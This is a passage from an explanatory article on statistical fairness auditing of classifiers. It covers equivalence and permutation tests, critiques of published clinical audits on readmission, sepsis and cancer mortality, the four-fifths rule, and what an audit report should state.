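| 160 / 40 | 10% / 20% | 0.14 | −1.1 to 21.1 | none |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 10% / 11% | 0.47 | −1.3 to 3.3 | gap is below 5 points |
| 20,000 / 20,000 | 10% / 11% | 0.001 | 0.5 to 1.5 | gap is below 5 points |
| 500 / 500 | 10% / 20% | below 0.0001 | 6.3 to 13.7 | gap is above 5 points |

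The first two audits fail to reject a gap of zero, but only the second shows that the gap is tolerable. The third rejects a gap of zero and shows that the gap is tolerable.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If both groups have a miss rate of 10%, an auditor needs about 620 positive records per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5 points, and about 3,900 to show that it is below 2 points. The auditor also has to choose the margin ε before seeing the data, because almost any result counts as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

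The test for harm can reject in either direction. Chugg and colleagues therefore split the initial wealth in their betting test between two games, one for each direction, and reject when either reaches 2/α times its own starting stake. This halves the level for each direction. The time to detect a gap Δ with tolerance ε grows roughly with 1/(Δ − ε)², so a 10-point gap takes about four times as long to detect with a tolerance of 5 points as with a tolerance of zero. Instead of halving the level, *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* uses the full level at whichever end of the tolerated range is closer to the data, which is valid in large samples.

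### Permutation versions

An ordinary shuffle can't test either of these hypotheses, because it produces data in which the gap is zero. Both tests require the statistic's distribution when the gap is exactly ε.

For a numerical outcome, such as the size of a prediction error, the auditor can subtract ε from every outcome in group B, shuffle the group labels, and test whether the remaining gap is below zero. The auditor then repeats the test on the original outcomes, this time adding ε and testing whether the gap is above zero. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value for equivalence. To test for harm, the auditor instead tests whether the gap is above zero after subtracting ε and below zero after adding it, then doubles the smaller p-value.

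These tests are exact if the groups' distributions differ only by a constant shift. The permutation method in *Testing for equivalence* (2018) allows the difference to vary from person to person, as long as it always goes in the same direction. The paper's simulations and examples show that the method needs wide margins to detect equivalence.

Shifting makes no sense for yes/no outcomes. The auditor can instead state the tolerance as an odds ratio and use the earlier formula for its exact interval. For the audit with 24 misses, that interval ran from 0.76 to 6.1, so the auditor could not conclude that the odds ratio is below 2. Alternatively, the auditor can shuffle the positive records, record the studentized gap from each shuffle, and compare (gap − ε)/SE and (gap + ε)/SE with the tails of the resulting distribution, where SE is the standard error in the real data. This works in large samples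 but doesn't keep the exact guarantee.

### A clinical audit that shuffled gender

Alu and colleagues created 1,000 synthetic patients, trained two models to predict hospital readmission, and tested them on 300 of the patients. They measured the gap in true positive rates between women and men. They then shuffled gender among all 300 patients 1,000 times, keeping predictions and outcomes fixed, so they tested the sharp null hypothesis rather than the hypothesis that true positive rates are equal.

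The difference hardly matters here because both groups had similar shares of positive records. The published rates imply that 51 of the 132 women and 60 of the 168 men were readmitted. The logistic regression detected 36 of those 51 women and 27 of those 60 men, a gap of 25.6 percentage points. Alu and colleagues report p = 0.008, and Fisher's test on the readmitted patients also gives 0.008.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. The paper describes it as bias that the model learned from the data, because the simulated outcomes include a gender effect. But in the simulated data, men really are less likely to be readmitted than women with the same age, weight and health. Even a model that used every patient's exact probability of readmission would have a gap if it flagged everyone above 50%. It would detect about 36% of readmitted women and 25% of readmitted men, assuming age and body mass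 index each have a standard deviation of one after scaling, because a larger share of the women's readmissions come from patients above the threshold. So a gap of about 11 percentage points would appear with no modeling error, and the test cannot separate that part from the rest of the gap.

The random forest had a gap of 5.5 points (p = 0.57). Alu and colleagues conclude that their audit can distinguish systematic discrimination from random variation, but the 95% interval for this gap runs from about −13 to 24 points, so the audit could easily have missed a serious disparity. Finding a significant gap in one model and not in the other also doesn't show that the models' gaps differ. To test that, the auditor would compute the difference between the two gaps and recompute it in every shuffle.

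They then removed gender from the logistic regression's inputs, and women's selection rate was still 8.9 points higher. They suggest that other features acted as proxies for gender, but they describe no link between gender and the other features in the synthetic data. The gap is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero in a test set of this size, so chance could plausibly explain it.

### A sepsis study that compared subgroups with everyone

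Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients*, trained 16 classifiers to predict which sepsis patients would die in the hospital. They used 1,000 shuffles to compare the AUC for each subgroup, including racial and language groups, with the AUC for the whole test set of 1,735 patients.

The whole test set includes the subgroup, so the two AUCs share patients. A simple way to handle this is to draw random sets of patients of the subgroup's size from the test set and see how often their AUC is at least as far from the overall AUC as the subgroup's is. This is the same as shuffling group labels between the subgroup and everyone else.

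Wang and colleagues do not describe their shuffle, but their p-values suggest that they treated the subgroup and the whole test set as two separate samples. English speakers were 1,536 of the 1,735 patients, and one classifier's AUC was 0.015 higher for them than for the whole test set, with p = 0.28. That p-value implies that the shuffled gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.026, which is what a standard approximation gives for two separate samples. Accounting for the overlap reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0065 and the p-value to about 0.01. They seem to have tested the null hypothesis that the subgroup and the whole test set are separate samples from one distribution, which cannot be true when the two share 1,536 people. This error makes the test far too conservative for large subgroups but barely affects small ones.

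The main findings come from the small subgroups. For Asian patients, 13 of the 16 classifiers had a significantly lower AUC, often by about 0.28. But the test set had only 50 Asian patients, and if they died at the overall rate, there were only about seven deaths among them. The 95% interval for a gap of 0.28 then runs from about 0.05 to 0.51. The 16 classifiers used the same three inputs and the same patients, so the 13 significant results are not independent evidence of a gap.

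The study also seems to have used one-tailed tests in the direction of each observed difference, which doubles the type I error rate. If the p-values are doubled to correct for this, all 13 results for Asian patients remain significant, but only two of the nine for Hispanic patients do. Wang and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons, although they tested 20 subgroups and 34 pairs of subgroups with each classifier. Even for a single classifier, a Bonferroni correction for the 20 subgroups requires p ≤ 0.0025, and none of the results for Asian patients meets that threshold. The study gives good reason to collect more data on these patients, but does not establish how much worse the classifiers perform for them.

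### A cancer study that used a ratio range

Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, audited a model that predicts death within 180 days to help doctors decide when to discuss end-of-life care. Their test set had 43,274 patients. They decided in advance to count a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 for two groups' true positive rates, false positive rates or selection rates as evidence of no racial bias, and did not use a permutation test.

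All the ratios and their 95% confidence intervals fell within that range. Checking the intervals against the range is in effect an equivalence test whose null hypothesis is that the ratio lies outside it, so the result supports a claim of similarity in a way that a large p-value could not.

The published intervals for true positive rates are too narrow. Only patients who died count toward this rate, but the interval widths match the sizes of the whole groups. For Asian and white patients, the published interval for the ratio is 0.97 to 1.01. With 373 deaths among the Asian patients and 2,268 among the white patients, it should be about 0.92 to 1.06. The corrected intervals for all the groups still fit within 0.80 to 1.25, so the conclusion holds. The ratios for Black and white patients also appear to be inverted, since the study's own rates show that the model flagged Black patients more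 often. Inverting the ratios doesn't change the conclusion, because 1.25 is 1/0.80, but it would mislead a reader about which group has more false alarms.

The larger issue is that the range allows big differences between groups. The model detected 72% of deaths among Black patients, so a ratio of 0.80 would permit a detection rate of 58% in another group. The model would then miss 42% of deaths in that group, compared with 28% among Black patients. The ratio of those miss rates is 1.5, well outside the same range. An auditor who sets a tolerance as a ratio therefore has to say which rate it applies to and why that much inequality is acceptable. Ganta and colleagues also excluded Native American patients because there were so few of them, so the audit supports no conclusion about that group.

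### The four-fifths rule

The lower limit of 0.80 comes from American employment law. Under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns selection rates, such as the share of applicants hired, not classifiers' error rates.

A ratio measures how large a difference is, while a significance test measures how strong the evidence is that a difference exists. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.6, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.65. If it hires 50% of 50,000 men and 48% of 50,000 women, the ratio is 0.96 and p is below one in a billion.

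The four-fifths rule makes many mistakes in small samples when auditors apply it to observed rates without allowing for chance. If two groups of 50 applicants have the same 30% chance of selection, one group's observed rate falls below four-fifths of the other's nearly half the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, written soon after the guidelines appeared, showed that the rule can produce high rates of both false positives and false negatives.

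Under the guidelines, a difference too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the rule is a crude way to decide which practices deserve scrutiny and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. US courts have used both the rule and significance tests, which often give different results.

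The rule may not last much longer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, put the rescission of the guidelines on its regulatory agenda. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's summary of the agenda, lists the rescission as a final rule, but the National Law Review points out that the agenda states the agency's intentions and does not change existing law. The Labor Department's copy of the guidelines, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on June 16, 2026. More recently, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind decades-old EEOC hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. No news of a final rescission had appeared by early December 2026. Rescission would remove the agencies' rule of thumb,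 but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind it, would still bar unjustified disparate impact in hiring.

### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge a result only if they know what the auditor tested. The table lists the details they need, using the audit with 24 misses as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The classifier misses sick people at the same rate in groups A and B. |
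| Shuffle scheme | Group labels shuffled among the 200 people with a positive true label, one record per person. |
| Statistic | Absolute difference in miss rates, chosen before the audit. |
| Number of shuffles | All possible shuffles, through Fisher's exact test; p = 0.10. |
| Group sizes | 160 positive records in group A with 16 misses; 40 in group B with 8 misses. |
| Gap with interval | 10 points higher in group B; 95% studentized bootstrap interval from −2.1 to 26.6 points. |
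| Correction | None, because the auditor planned only this comparison. |

For each group, the report should give the count in the metric's denominator and the number of errors. Wang and colleagues give the number of test patients in each subgroup but not the number of deaths, although the number of deaths matters more for AUC. If the auditor also tests against a tolerance ε, the report should state its value, the reason for choosing it, and which side bears the burden of proof.

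For this audit, the conclusion might read, "The data do not show a difference in miss rates, but they cannot rule out that the classifier misses group B far more often." "We found no evidence of bias" would be literally true, but many readers would take it to mean that the classifier is fair.
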